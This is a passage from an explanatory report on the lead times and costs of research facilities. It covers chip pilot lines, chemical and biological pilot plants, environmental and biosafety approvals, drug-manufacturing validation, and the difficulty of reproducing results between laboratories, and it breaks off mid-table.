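A second line cannot shorten those steps, because nobody can print the tenth layer before the ninth is there. But a wafer spends much of the three months waiting for tools, and a second line can shorten the queues. Suppose the steps themselves take 18 days and the tools are busy 80% of the time. In the queueing model used earlier for robotic workcells, the total time is the processing time divided by (1 − u), where u is the utilization:

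| Identical lines sharing the same work | Utilization | Days per wafer | Dependent rounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90 | 4 |
| 2 | 40% | 30 | 12 |
| 4 | 20% | 22.5 | 16 |
| 10 | 8% | 19.6 | 19 |

The owner can get most of the second line's benefit without building it, by having staff move a few urgent wafers to the front of every queue. Those wafers then wait only for the job already in the tool. In the same model, they take about 32 days on the single line, compared with 30 days with two. Chipmakers do this routinely. A researcher in a hurry needs the second line only when too many wafers are urgent for this to work.

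Rapidus is trying to shorten the time wafers spend in the fab by processing each one singly, according to James (2026) in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. Many fabs heat or clean wafers in batches, so the first to arrive must wait until the batch is full. The gain could be large for a company that is still learning. In the 30 months between the start of its pilot line and the earliest production date, Rapidus could complete ten rounds at 90 days each, or twenty at 45 days, planning each round from the results of the last. The drawback is lower throughput per tool. A furnace that takes a hundred wafers for five hours processes twenty an hour, while a machine that takes one wafer for ten minutes processes six.

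Researchers also avoid full rounds where they can. In a short loop, they make only the few layers relevant to a question and may have an answer in days. They can also test 25 versions in a single pass by giving each of the 25 wafers in a carrier a different recipe at one step. Both methods can miss problems that appear only when the whole chip is made, such as damage to an earlier layer from a later heating step.

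Extra pilot lines are most useful when a research programme has many independent questions. Two lines can develop two kinds of transistor at once, or process enough wafers to tell a real improvement in yield from luck. One line can try a new metal that might contaminate tools without putting the other line's tools at risk, and if one line's only scanner breaks down, the other can keep running. When a single process needs ten rounds that each depend on the last, a second line does little beyond shortening the queues. At Albany's pace, it would also take about three years to open, and ten rounds of 90 days each would be finished by then.

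## Pilot plants for chemicals and biological products

A chemical pilot plant usually costs far less than a chip line. An engineer writing in the trade magazine Efficient Plant gives $5–10 million as a plausible price, compared with $150 million for the full-scale plant. But a single run can last weeks or months, and neither a larger budget nor a second pilot plant shortens it.

### What engineers learn from a pilot run

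A dense culture of microbes gives off roughly 13 watts of heat per litre. A ten-litre bench fermenter therefore has to lose 130 watts, which a little cooling water can carry away. A 25,000-litre tank has to lose 325 kilowatts and has less wall area per litre, so it needs cooling coils or an external heat exchanger. Gertenbach and Cooper warn that the tubes of these exchangers can clog when solids drop out of the cooling liquid (*Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot*, 2009).

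A microbial culture can use up the oxygen dissolved in its liquid in about ten seconds, but a stirrer may need a minute to mix a large tank evenly, so microbes moving around the tank repeatedly pass through zones short of oxygen. These changes in oxygen supply can alter their metabolism and lower the yield, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Stray microbes are also more likely to get into a large fermenter, because it has more surface to sterilise and needs a longer series of smaller tanks to grow the starting culture.

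Impurities in recycled solvent take longer to appear. Suppose each pass through the plant adds one unit of an impurity, and the operators then replace 2% of the solvent with fresh. After n passes the solvent contains

(1 − 0.98^n) ÷ 0.02 units.

| Passes | Days, at eight hours per pass | Units of impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 50 | 17 | 32 |
| 150 | 50 | 48 |
| No limit | – | 50 |

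A single batch contains only a fiftieth of the impurity that will build up in the full-scale plant. Adding the impurity to fresh solvent would show sooner whether the process can tolerate the higher level, but only if the chemist already knows which substance will build up.

Tests of ageing are just as hard to speed up. A catalyst meant to last two years may lose activity so slowly that engineers need months to measure the decline. They can age it faster by heating it, but it may then fail for a different reason than it would in normal use. Mammalian cells, which make many modern drugs, divide roughly once a day, so checking that a cell line still works after sixty divisions takes about two months.

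### The six-tenths rule

Engineers estimate the cost of a plant from the known cost of a similar one with the formula

C2 = C1 × (Q2 ÷ Q1)^0.6,

where C is the capital cost and Q the capacity. A plant ten times larger costs 10^0.6, or about four, times as much.

The exponent comes mainly from geometry. Jones, who worked for Dow Chemical, demonstrates this with folded paper cups in *Why Big Always Wins*. A sheet twice as wide has four times the area, but the cup folded from it holds eight times as much, so the material needed grows as the volume to the power of two thirds. Jones adds that measured costs of industrial vessels follow the same rule.

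Other parts of a plant scale differently, and AIChE's *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering* recommends averaging the exponents, weighted by each part's share of the cost. Suppose tanks and pipes make up 60% of the cost and follow the two-thirds rule. Controls make up 20% and cost the same at any size. The other 20% goes on filters already at the largest size sold, so more capacity requires more filters. The average exponent is then 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

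That figure holds only for modest changes in size. In a tenfold expansion, the filters cost twice as much as the whole original plant, and the total is five times the original cost rather than four. Enlarging high-pressure vessels also saves less than the rule implies, because a wider vessel needs a thicker wall. A worked example in Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from first principles* gives an exponent of 0.64, which makes a tenfold expansion cost 4.4 times as much.

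### Ten small plants or one large one

A larger plant makes each tonne of product cheaper for a manufacturer, but a run in a tank ten times larger still gives a researcher only one result. Copying a pilot plant therefore forgoes economies of scale, although the copies get cheaper as more are built, because engineers reuse the drawings and builders make fewer mistakes.

Weber and Snowden-Swan, in *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise*, collected estimates of how much the cost per plant falls each time the number built doubles. It falls by no more than about 10% when builders assemble the plants on site. The figure was 12% for equipment that removes sulphur from power-station smoke, and about 20% in a survey of more than forty chemical processes, though the survey figure includes savings from operating experience. The table applies the lowest and highest rates to a hypothetical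 $10 million pilot plant.

| Option | Total cost | Runs at once | Cost per simultaneous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant, ten times larger | $40 million | 1 | $40 million |
| Ten identical plants, no savings | $100 million | 10 | $10 million |
| Ten plants, 10% saved per doubling | $80 million | 10 | $8 million |
| Ten plants, 20% saved per doubling | $63 million | 10 | $6.3 million |

An owner in a hurry would save less than this, because the savings come from building plants one after another. Ten crews that start on the same day can share a design but can't learn from each other's mistakes, and any fault in the design will appear in all ten plants.

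Under the six-tenths rule, a plant a tenth of the size costs a quarter as much, so four 1,000-litre pilot plants cost as much as one 10,000-litre plant. How small a pilot plant can be depends on its purpose. Chemical Processing's *Pilot Plants Are Getting Smarter and Smaller* describes a trend toward "minimum viable" pilots but warns that an undersized one may miss the effects that decide whether the full-scale plant works. Gertenbach and Cooper add that narrow pipes clog more easily, so a very small plant can also have problems that a large one would not.

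### Costs and schedules of recent pilot plants

BioMADE, a non-profit partnership that the US Defense Department helped create in 2020, is setting up three fermentation sites that outside companies can use. The costs and floor areas come from BioMADE (2025), Iowa State University (2025) and Manufacturing USA's *BioMADE Finalizes $132M National Security Investment in Demonstration-Scale Biomanufacturing Facility in Minnesota*.

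| | Hayward, California | Near Ames, Iowa | Maple Grove, Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2025 | August 2025 | April 2025 |
| Investment | At least $80 million | $40 million | At least $132 million |
| Floor area | Nearly 25,000 sq ft | 15,000 sq ft | 122,000 sq ft |
| Cost per sq ft | $3,200 | $2,670 | $1,080 |
| Largest fermenters | 4,000 litres | 10,000 litres | Two of 25,000 litres |
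| Original opening date | Early 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Hayward was supposed to be the quickest of the three sites to open, because BioMADE was taking over an existing pilot plant from the chemical company Lygos. But Biofuels Digest's *The Digest’s 2026 Multi-Slide Guide to the Bioindustrial Manufacturing Ecosystem* (2026) gave opening dates of 2027 to 2028 for all three, which puts Hayward about a year late at best. Maple Grove's schedule is also tight. According to Indian Chemical News' *Burns & McDonnell to lead EPC services for new BioMADE pilot facility* (2026), BioMADE's choice of a contractor to design and build the plant became public only in April 2026, which leaves at most twenty months for a 2027 opening.

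The six-tenths rule predicts Maple Grove's cost fairly well. Scaling up from the Iowa site's 10,000 litres to 50,000 gives $105 million, compared with at least $132 million in the plan. For Hayward, the rule gives $23 million, less than a third of the real figure. Much of Hayward's budget probably goes on equipment that fermenter volume doesn't reflect, such as centrifuges, membrane filters, evaporators and spray dryers for purifying whatever customers bring. A cost estimate for copying a shared pilot plant should therefore start from its whole equipment list rather than the size of its tanks.

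Verbio's new plant in Bitterfeld, Germany, which started up in October 2026, turns a rapeseed product into ingredients for detergents and plastics. Chemical Online's *Verbio Starts Industrial Production Of Renewable Chemicals* (2026) reports that it cost nearly €100 million and can produce up to 60,000 tonnes a year. By the six-tenths rule, a pilot plant a hundredth of that size would cost about €6 million, which is within the range that the engineer in Efficient Plant gave.

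Battery makers need larger pilot plants to test whether a cell design still works when it is produced at full speed. The UK Battery Industrialisation Centre in Coventry rents out a production line for this purpose. The government first announced £80 million for it and planned to open it in 2020. It opened in July 2021 and cost £130 million.

Companies share these sites because each needs one for only a few runs and can't justify building its own. Contract plants offer the same service, but AIChE reports that a customer may get a slot as soon as the contractor has the necessary instructions or may wait more than a year. More pilot plants could save some customers a year of waiting. Suitable equipment can also be hard to find. Geno, an American company developing a plant-based ingredient for nylon, needed fermenters of 50,000 to 100,000 litres and went to Europe to find them. No single contractor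 there had everything it needed, so it hired several.

### Prefabricated plants

Manufacturers can build much of a pilot plant in a factory. They mount pumps, small tanks, pipes and controls on a steel frame, called a skid, and test them together before delivery. They also build cleanroom pods, which are complete rooms with their own air supply that movers can roll into an ordinary warehouse. Factory workers do the piping and wiring for both while the owner waits for permits and other crews lay the foundations.

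The site still needs power, water, drains and waste treatment. Engineers have to connect the modules and commission the whole plant, and operators have to learn to run it. A medicine maker must also validate the process for regulators.

In the invented thirty-month schedule at the start, equipment ordered at month 8 arrives at month 20 and waits two months for the building. If the factory also builds the rooms during those twelve months, installation can begin at month 20. Factory testing might save another month of commissioning. The first result would then come at month 27, only three months sooner, because installation still can't begin until the factory delivers. To save more time, the owner would have to order a standard design earlier or find a manufacturer with modules in stock.

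Sellers report larger time savings. GE used to tell customers that its prefabricated factory for biological drugs could be running in about 18 months, compared with up to three years for a conventional one. This is a sales comparison, not a measurement of matched projects, and part of the time saved probably comes from buying a finished design.

The German vaccine company BioNTech has tried something similar with shipping containers. In February 2022 it announced small vaccine factories for Africa, each made of two modules of six containers. It expected the first module to arrive in the second half of that year and production to start about twelve months later. The first containers reached Kigali, Rwanda, in March 2023. When BioNTech inaugurated the site that December, it expected to make the first validation batches in 2025, about three years after the announcement. The containers were a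 few months late, but most of the time went on work after they arrived.

Jones argues that container plants can compete on cost only if their makers produce many identical ones. Weber and Snowden-Swan calculated how much repeated production might lower the cost of a small plant that turns sewage sludge or manure into oil. The first plant would cost $166,300 per barrel of daily output. The 1,500th would cost $54,740 if each doubling of the number built cut the cost by 10%, or $15,800 if it cut the cost by 20%. Researchers rarely need 1,500 copies of one pilot plant, but they could benefit if manufacturers sold the same skids to ordinary factories.

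### Skipping the pilot stage

Companies sometimes go straight from the laboratory to full scale, as governments have done in wartime. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) found that some firms build a pilot plant only as a last resort, because even a small one can make a project uneconomic. If a computer model could replace the pilot plant, the company would save the time needed to build and run it.

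Skipping the pilot plant is reasonable for familiar steps. Gertenbach and Cooper say that a plant for distilling ethanol from water probably needs no pilot, unless it recycles one of the liquids into the process. Calculation can also rule out bad ideas without the expense of a pilot plant. For example, laboratories that make fuel from algae usually collect the cells in a centrifuge. Gertenbach and Cooper calculate that a medium-sized fuel plant would have to process 320,000 gallons of pond water a minute, and they cite a centrifuging cost of $1,000–1,500 per dry ton of algae. If the algae are 15% oil, centrifuging alone would cost at least $23 per gallon of fuel.

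Engineers can also find subtler faults during design. Efficient Plant (2019) describes a pilot plant for capturing carbon dioxide from coal power stations. Before building it, the engineers found that the membranes they had proposed for the second stage would not work, so they switched to a more conventional method.

Models are much less reliable for steps that nobody has run at scale, because a model includes only the reactions and impurities that its makers know about. Merrow and colleagues examined 43 plants, most of them using some new technology. In the second half-year after start-up, 22 of them produced less than 85% of their design capacity, the usual minimum target. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, and the others 66%. Four factors accounted for 90% of the variation between plants:

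output (% of design) = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S.

N is the number of steps new to commercial use. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and material calculations based on data from existing plants rather than on theory. W rates the difficulty of handling waste from 0 to 5, and S is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise. A liquids plant with two new steps and a waste rating of 2 would reach 91% of its design capacity if all the calculations were based on data from existing plants, but only 58% if they were all based on theory. A solids plant would be 18 percentage points lower in both cases. *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology* (Merrow, 1986) traces the trouble with solids mainly to physical and mechanical problems, such as abrasion and the way the material moves, rather than to chemistry.

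These plants date from the 1960s and 1970s, and today's simulations are far better. The study also compared theory with data from commercial rather than pilot plants. Gertenbach and Cooper describe McNulty's review of 41 mining and chemical projects, which is more direct evidence.

| Projects | Output compared with design | Typical preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Over 90% within six months | Mature technology, thorough piloting of risky steps |
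| 5 | About 90% after nearly two years | New technology, prototype equipment or incomplete pilot tests |
| 6 | 80% after two years | Often very limited piloting, important steps left out or rushed construction |
| 7 | Three closed within three years | Pilot runs, if any, only to make product; chemistry poorly understood |

The review can't show how much of the difference was due to piloting, because the best group also used mature technology. But a pilot plant can be worthwhile even if it prevents few failures. A $10 million plant pays for itself on a $150 million project if it lowers the chance of a total loss by seven percentage points, leaving aside the cost of the delay.

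Skipping the pilot plant may not save time. Design faults rarely delay construction, so a company may discover them only when it starts the finished plant. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, found that firms typically need four or five years to fix the basic performance problems of an innovative plant. By comparison, BioMADE expects to open each of its pilot plants within about three years of announcing it.

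## Environmental permits, biosafety approval and drug-manufacturing validation

Most new laboratories need little official approval beyond a building permit and a fire inspection. An owner can install pipetting robots, an electron microscope or a furnace for new materials without asking a regulator to approve the experiments. Approval takes up much of the lead time only for heavily polluting plants, laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and plants that make medicines. The table gives rough American figures.

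| Work | Approval needed, besides a building permit | Time it usually adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bench chemistry, materials, electronics | Registration as a producer of hazardous waste, limits on stored solvents | Days to weeks |
| Low-risk biology | Institution's biosafety committee, for much genetic engineering | Weeks |
| Animal experiments | Institution's animal care committee | 1–2 months |
| Chemical pilot plant | State air permit, permission to discharge waste water | Months |
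| Large chip factory | Air permit before construction | Up to 12–18 months |
| Dangerous microbes | Tests of the building, federal registration for listed microbes | Months to years |
| Medicines for sale | Qualification, validation and inspection | 1–2 years |

Abolishing a permit may save less time than the permit takes. In the hypothetical thirty-month schedule, removing the four months of permits would bring the first result forward by only two months, because the instruments would still arrive at month 20.

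### Air permits and environmental review

Under the Clean Air Act, the owner of a large new source of air pollution must get a permit through New Source Review before starting construction. The owner estimates the emissions, chooses equipment to reduce them and shows that the air nearby will stay within legal limits. "Large" means 250 tons of a pollutant a year for most plants, 100 tons for some industries, including chemicals, and as little as 10 tons in the areas with the worst smog. A laboratory that let 1,000 litres of ethanol evaporate in a year would emit less than one ton.

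Chip factories can be big enough to need the full permit procedure. In 2017 a group of presidential advisers reported that the procedure could take 12–18 months for some large projects, and that some executives considered the Clean Air Act the main barrier to timely permits (PCAST's *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors*). These were slow cases, so the range isn't an average.

State and local agencies issue most of these permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) itself issues less than 5% of environmental permits, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. New federal rules may therefore do little for an applicant whose local office is short of staff. In 2022, local officials in Malta, New York, were working out of a trailer to process the permits for one chip plant.

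The National Environmental Policy Act also requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund or approve. Agencies exempt about 90% of proposals from detailed review because they belong to classes that rarely do much harm, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. For the rest, an agency writes a short environmental assessment or, if it expects significant harm, a full environmental impact statement. VerWey cites a government count of 1,276 impact statements from 2010 to 2018, which took 4.5 years on average. Many of those were for roads, dams and mines, so the average is a poor guide to how long a laboratory's statement would take. A laboratory built with private money usually avoids the review. Micron's subsidised memory-chip factory in New York needed a full statement, which is partly why it broke ground more than three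 years after it was announced.

Since 2022 the federal government has changed these rules several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Chip projects can join FAST-41, a programme that gives large projects a review timetable and tracks their progress publicly |
| 2023 | Congress sets deadlines of one year for assessments and two years for impact statements |
| 2024 | Congress exempts many subsidised chip projects from federal review, including those under construction by the end of the year |
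| 2025 | Owners can pay a fee to halve the 2023 deadlines |
| May 2026 | The EPA proposes to allow some construction before the air permit |
| November 2026 | The Senate passes a broad permitting bill |

EPA's proposal, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), would let owners who are waiting for a permit put up structures that emit nothing. This would matter most to chip plants and large pilot plants. The requirements for polluting equipment would stay the same, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026).

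If builders could do six months of work on foundations and walls during the permit wait, Exyte's typical American chip factory would take 32 months instead of 38, still 13 months longer than one in Taiwan. The owner would risk the agency refusing the permit or demanding equipment that doesn't fit the new walls.

The Senate passed its permitting reform bill by 62 votes to 33 and sent it to the House (Chastain, *Senate Passes Permitting Reform Bill, Sending It to the House*, 2026). The bill would shorten reviews under several environmental laws and limit access to the courts. Supporters say long reviews delay energy, mining and infrastructure projects, while critics fear the bill would reduce scrutiny of environmental harm (Jones, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, 2026). Few laboratories need these reviews, so the bill would probably help them mainly by speeding up power connections.

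Singapore saves time by preparing sites before companies ask for them. According to VerWey, the government has set up four industrial estates for chipmakers, with roads and power in place. Some of the buildings come with chilled water, bulk gases, high ceilings and protection from vibration. Exyte allows seven months before construction in Singapore and Malaysia, half what it allows in the United States. Another government could do the same for pilot plants by studying the ground, water and traffic of a whole estate once, so that each tenant would have to report only the added effects of its own equipment.

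For a research plant, permission to change equipment later can matter as much as permission to build. Oregon sets one emissions limit for a whole site and lets the owner change equipment freely as long as emissions stay below it. VerWey reports that this kind of flexible permit let Intel make 150 to 200 changes at its plant in Aloha without a separate review of each, which saved hundreds of business days. Engineers on a pilot line constantly change gases and tools, so the line would gain more from such a permit than a factory that makes the same chip for years.

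Much of the wait for an air permit seems avoidable. The EPA aims to decide within six months. If agencies can meet that goal without dropping any checks, between half and two thirds of the 12–18 months is spent waiting in a queue or repeatedly exchanging documents. A careful owner would still need to calculate the emissions, model where the wind will carry them and choose the filters. This work can take a few months and overlap with the design.

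The checks are well justified, because chip factories use toxic gases and produce thousands of tons of hazardous waste a year. In the early 1980s, investigators found that solvents had leaked into the groundwater from underground tanks at Silicon Valley chip plants, and some of the clean-up is still going on. PCAST, which wanted faster permits, also pointed out that companies don't always have a financial reason to limit harm to their neighbours. CSIS estimates that delaying a $20 billion factory costs up to $1 billion a year, which is a much better reason to hire more permit staff than to stop checking for leaks.

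### Biosafety levels

American laboratories use four biosafety levels, which depend on the microbe and on what people do with it.

| Level | Microbes | What the building must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless to healthy adults | A door, a sink and benches that staff can clean easily |
| 2 | Moderate hazard, such as salmonella | Restricted access, cabinets that draw droplets away from the worker, a way to sterilise waste |
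| 3 | Serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows inward and leaves outdoors, rooms that staff can seal for fumigation |
| 4 | Life-threatening and often untreatable, such as Ebola | Airtight rooms, double filters on the exhaust, sterilisation of all liquid waste, and air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets |

Most routine biology is done at biosafety levels 1 and 2, where an ordinary laboratory needs only modest changes. At level 3, the ventilation becomes a safety system that keeps microbes in by holding the laboratory's air pressure below the corridor's, unlike in a cleanroom.

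During commissioning, engineers adjust the fans until air flows inward through every door. They then switch off a fan or cut the power and check that the flow never reverses. They also look for leaks in walls, pipes and cable openings. An independent specialist verifies the results.

If the laboratory wants to use microbes or toxins on the federal list of "select agents", it must then register with a programme that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) run together. Inspectors visit to compare the records with the building. Neither tuberculosis bacteria nor the Covid virus is on the list, so a level 3 laboratory for those does not have to register, but it still needs the engineering tests.

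### The Kansas and Boston laboratories

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas, will study animal diseases, and the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL) at Boston University study human ones. At both, about five years passed between the end of construction and the start of biosafety level 3 work, for very different reasons.

| | NBAF, Kansas | NEIDL, Boston |
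|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 574,000 sq ft | 192,000 sq ft |
| Cost | $1.25 billion | $200 million |
| Cost per sq ft | $2,180 | $1,040 |
| Choice of site or award of funds | 2009 | September 2003 |
| End of construction | May 2022 | September 2008 |
| Level 3 work | Expected from spring 2027 | January 2014 |
| Final level 4 approval | No date | December 2017 |

NBAF was supposed to cost $451 million and open in 2016, according to Fortune's *New national biosecurity lab for studying animal and plant diseases* (2023). A scientific panel questioned building it in cattle country with a history of destructive tornadoes, and the cost rose after designers strengthened the building. Economic problems and resistance from politicians in rival states also delayed construction.

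The Department of Homeland Security, which built NBAF, said it had finished the project within its $1.25 billion budget (HDIAC, a Pentagon information centre). But the USDA, which was to run the laboratory, hired outside reviewers in 2023 to check the commissioning records. They found five failures, 117 inconclusive results and 57 missing ones. The USDA took over the building anyway in February 2024, because it thought this was the fastest way to get repairs done.

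The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) reports that the USDA's contractor listed 115 types of problem, many repeated in hundreds of places. Sixteen were serious enough to make the laboratory fail its federal inspection, including faults in room seals, air pressure and the continuity of the air supply. The repairs and second commissioning cost about $43 million, or 3.4% of the construction cost. Another $35 million went on running laboratories that couldn't do the work they were built for.

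In July 2026 the USDA planned to submit the level 3 records in November and expected registration in spring 2027. On that schedule, the regulator accounts for about six months of the five-year wait. Incomplete tests, the handover between two departments, and repairs took up the rest. Waiving registration would have saved at most six months. If officials had also waived the tests, staff might have worked with dangerous microbes in rooms that leaked.

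Boston's delay came mostly from a dispute about the site. Residents sued in 2005 and 2006, arguing that the environmental reviews had not properly considered the risks or other locations. The state's highest court agreed with them in December 2007, when the building was 70% complete (The Scientist's *Another bump for Boston biolab*, 2007). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then carried out a much larger risk assessment. NIH's 2,717-page *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment* (2012) covers 13 microbes, considers both accidents and deliberate attacks, and compares the Boston site with a suburban and a rural one.

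The first assessment had considered only a complete failure of the level 4 laboratory and found the risk negligible. The second also found the risk very low, and a federal judge accepted that assessment in 2013 (Jahnke, *Federal Court Supports NIH Review of Biolab Safety Risks*, 2013). The CDC then took more than three years to approve level 4 work, and Boston's health commission took another year (BU Today, *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light*, 2017). Litigation and reassessment thus took about five of the nine years after construction, federal review about three and city review about one.

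NIH could probably have avoided most of the first five years without making the laboratory less safe. Its second assessment took a little over four years, counting from when it appointed expert advisers in March 2008. The university needed five years to design and build the laboratory, so if NIH had started a full assessment when it awarded the money, it would have finished before the building was ready. The city could also have reviewed the laboratory while the CDC was reviewing it.

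Both delays hindered research. BU Today notes that Ebola sickened tens of thousands of people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, while the laboratory was waiting for permission to study the virus. In Kansas, the delay has reduced research capacity because the USDA stopped research at NBAF's predecessor on Plum Island, New York, in 2025 and continued only diagnostic work there.

Accidents show why the tests matter, though. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, apparently because workers had left out an exhaust filter, and killed more than 60 people. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected nearby farms. NBAF will study the same virus in a major cattle-farming region.

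### Good manufacturing practice

Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally enforced quality rules for making medicines, requires makers to show that their equipment and process reliably produce uncontaminated products, because testing the finished product isn't enough. A sterility test destroys the vial, so the maker can test only a sample from each batch. If 1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated and the maker tests 20, the chance of finding at least one bad vial is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%.

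The table follows a tank for growing the cells that make an antibody drug. The durations are typical rather than legal requirements.

| Stage | What the maker does | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Design qualification | Checks on paper that the design can do the job | 1–3, during design |
| Installation qualification | Checks the tank, valves and sensors against the drawings | 1–2 |
| Operational qualification | Runs the tank with water and tests its temperature control, alarms and cleaning | 1–3 |
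| Performance qualification | Shows that the whole system works under normal conditions | 1–3 |
| Process validation | Makes several full-scale batches in a row, usually three, that all meet the specification | 3–6 |
| Regulatory review and inspection | Answers the regulator's questions and opens the plant to inspectors | 4–12 |

The stages from installation to approval take 10–26 months in total. The regulator's part takes a little under half of that, including only a week or two of on-site inspection. The review takes about four months for a new plant making a drug already on sale, and ten to twelve for a new drug. A government could shorten this wait by hiring more reviewers or by letting the maker submit its records in stages.

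Process validation is harder to shorten because cells need time to grow. If a batch takes seven weeks from frozen cells to purified drug, three batches run one after another take 21 weeks. Starting them two weeks apart cuts that to 11 weeks, but a fault in the process may then spoil all three. A company can also start commercial production before approval and store the drug, as vaccine makers did during the COVID-19 pandemic, if somebody will pay for any batches that regulators reject.

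These checks exist because bad medicines have killed people. In 2012 a Massachusetts pharmacy that supplied hospitals and clinics nationwide sold steroid injections contaminated with a fungus. About 750 people fell ill and more than 60 died. The pharmacy had avoided regular federal inspection by operating as a pharmacy rather than a drug manufacturer.

Research needs much less of this. GMP doesn't apply to drugs that chemists test only in cells, and since 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has exempted most drugs for first human trials from its detailed production rules. Makers must still control quality, but they normally leave full process validation until a drug is close to approval. A pilot plant for early trials can therefore start making doses after a few months of qualification.

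### The 2025 order and PreCheck

In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make it easier to build drug plants in the United States. The White House's *Executive Order 14293* (2025) cites industry estimates that new capacity may take as long as five to ten years. The lower figure is plausible, since three years of planning and construction followed by 10–26 months of qualification and review add up to between just under four and just over five years. The upper figure probably describes troubled projects or includes some development of the drug itself.

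The order directed the FDA to remove duplicate requirements and give more advice before plants open. It also made the EPA the lead agency for any environmental impact statement required for a drug plant, and directed the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a standard permit for building such plants near water.

The FDA responded with PreCheck, a pilot programme for new American plants. Companies can show the agency their plans during design and construction. They can also put the details of the building in a master file, which the FDA can review before it receives any drug application. FDA staff then meet the company before it applies and may inspect the plant earlier in the review. The agency received more than 80 requests and chose seven plants in June 2026, including Eli Lilly's and Regeneron's (FDA).

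Manufacturers in PreCheck must still run their own tests, and the FDA does not promise them faster approval or a favourable inspection. The programme could save time by catching faults early. If a reviewer spots a badly placed air duct on a drawing, an engineer can move it in an afternoon, whereas fixing it in a finished plant may mean tearing out a ceiling and repeating months of qualification. There is no measured time saving yet from any of the seven plants in the first group. The FDA limited the group to seven because the work takes so much staff time.

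For now, PreCheck will do little for research pilot plants. It excludes existing plants and their extensions, which are often the quickest way to add capacity. Participants must also apply to sell a medicine made at the new plant and, once the FDA approves the medicine, keep making it there for at least three years.

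## Getting the same results in a second laboratory

In the hypothetical thirty-month schedule, the new laboratory's staff have three months to reproduce the old laboratory's result on a battery test. Real laboratories have sometimes needed a year or more, even with the same equipment. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described seeing a new glass-blowing machine in Hungary that made only flawed light bulbs for a year, although an identical machine was working well in Germany.

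Polanyi's explanation was tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. His best-known example is cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and must turn more tightly the slower the bicycle is going. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

### Copying a laser

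The sociologist Harry Collins found a good test of the idea in the early 1970s. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories wanted one. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, interviewed their scientists, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped them.

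Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins counted twelve such transfers of know-how, and in four of them somebody went to work at the other laboratory. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Two attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built one ended in failure.

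In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a laser circuit diagram that was correct but did not give the length of a wire. Scientists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Those who had only the diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which meant a longer wire. The laser needs a very short pulse of electricity to avoid sparking, and a longer wire has more inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current.

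Written information could also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape and an American one used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

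Scientists building lasers often didn't talk to each other because they were competing. Some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and one in Canada admitted that published articles never contained enough detail for others to build the laser. Secrecy caused only part of the trouble, because even the most open laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers and so could not explain everything. A Canadian expert learned only from experience that one laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant.

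Collins chose a new device partly because it would show the effect clearly, and laboratories probably have less trouble copying mature equipment. A later article on the TEA laser gave scale drawings and part numbers. Even with these, one American group began by telephoning the article's authors to check the tolerances.

### Comparisons between biology laboratories

Biologists have since compared laboratories more systematically. The breast-cell case in the table comes from *Reproducible Research* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2014), which describes a paper that Hines, Bissell and colleagues published that year. The worm data come from *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility* (Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues, 2017) and *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025), a review by the same programme. The drug tests come from *A Multi-center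 Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019).

| | Sorting breast cells | Worm lifespan | Drug response of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| What they shared | Tissue, written protocol | Worm strains, written protocol | Cells, drugs, growth supplements, written protocol |
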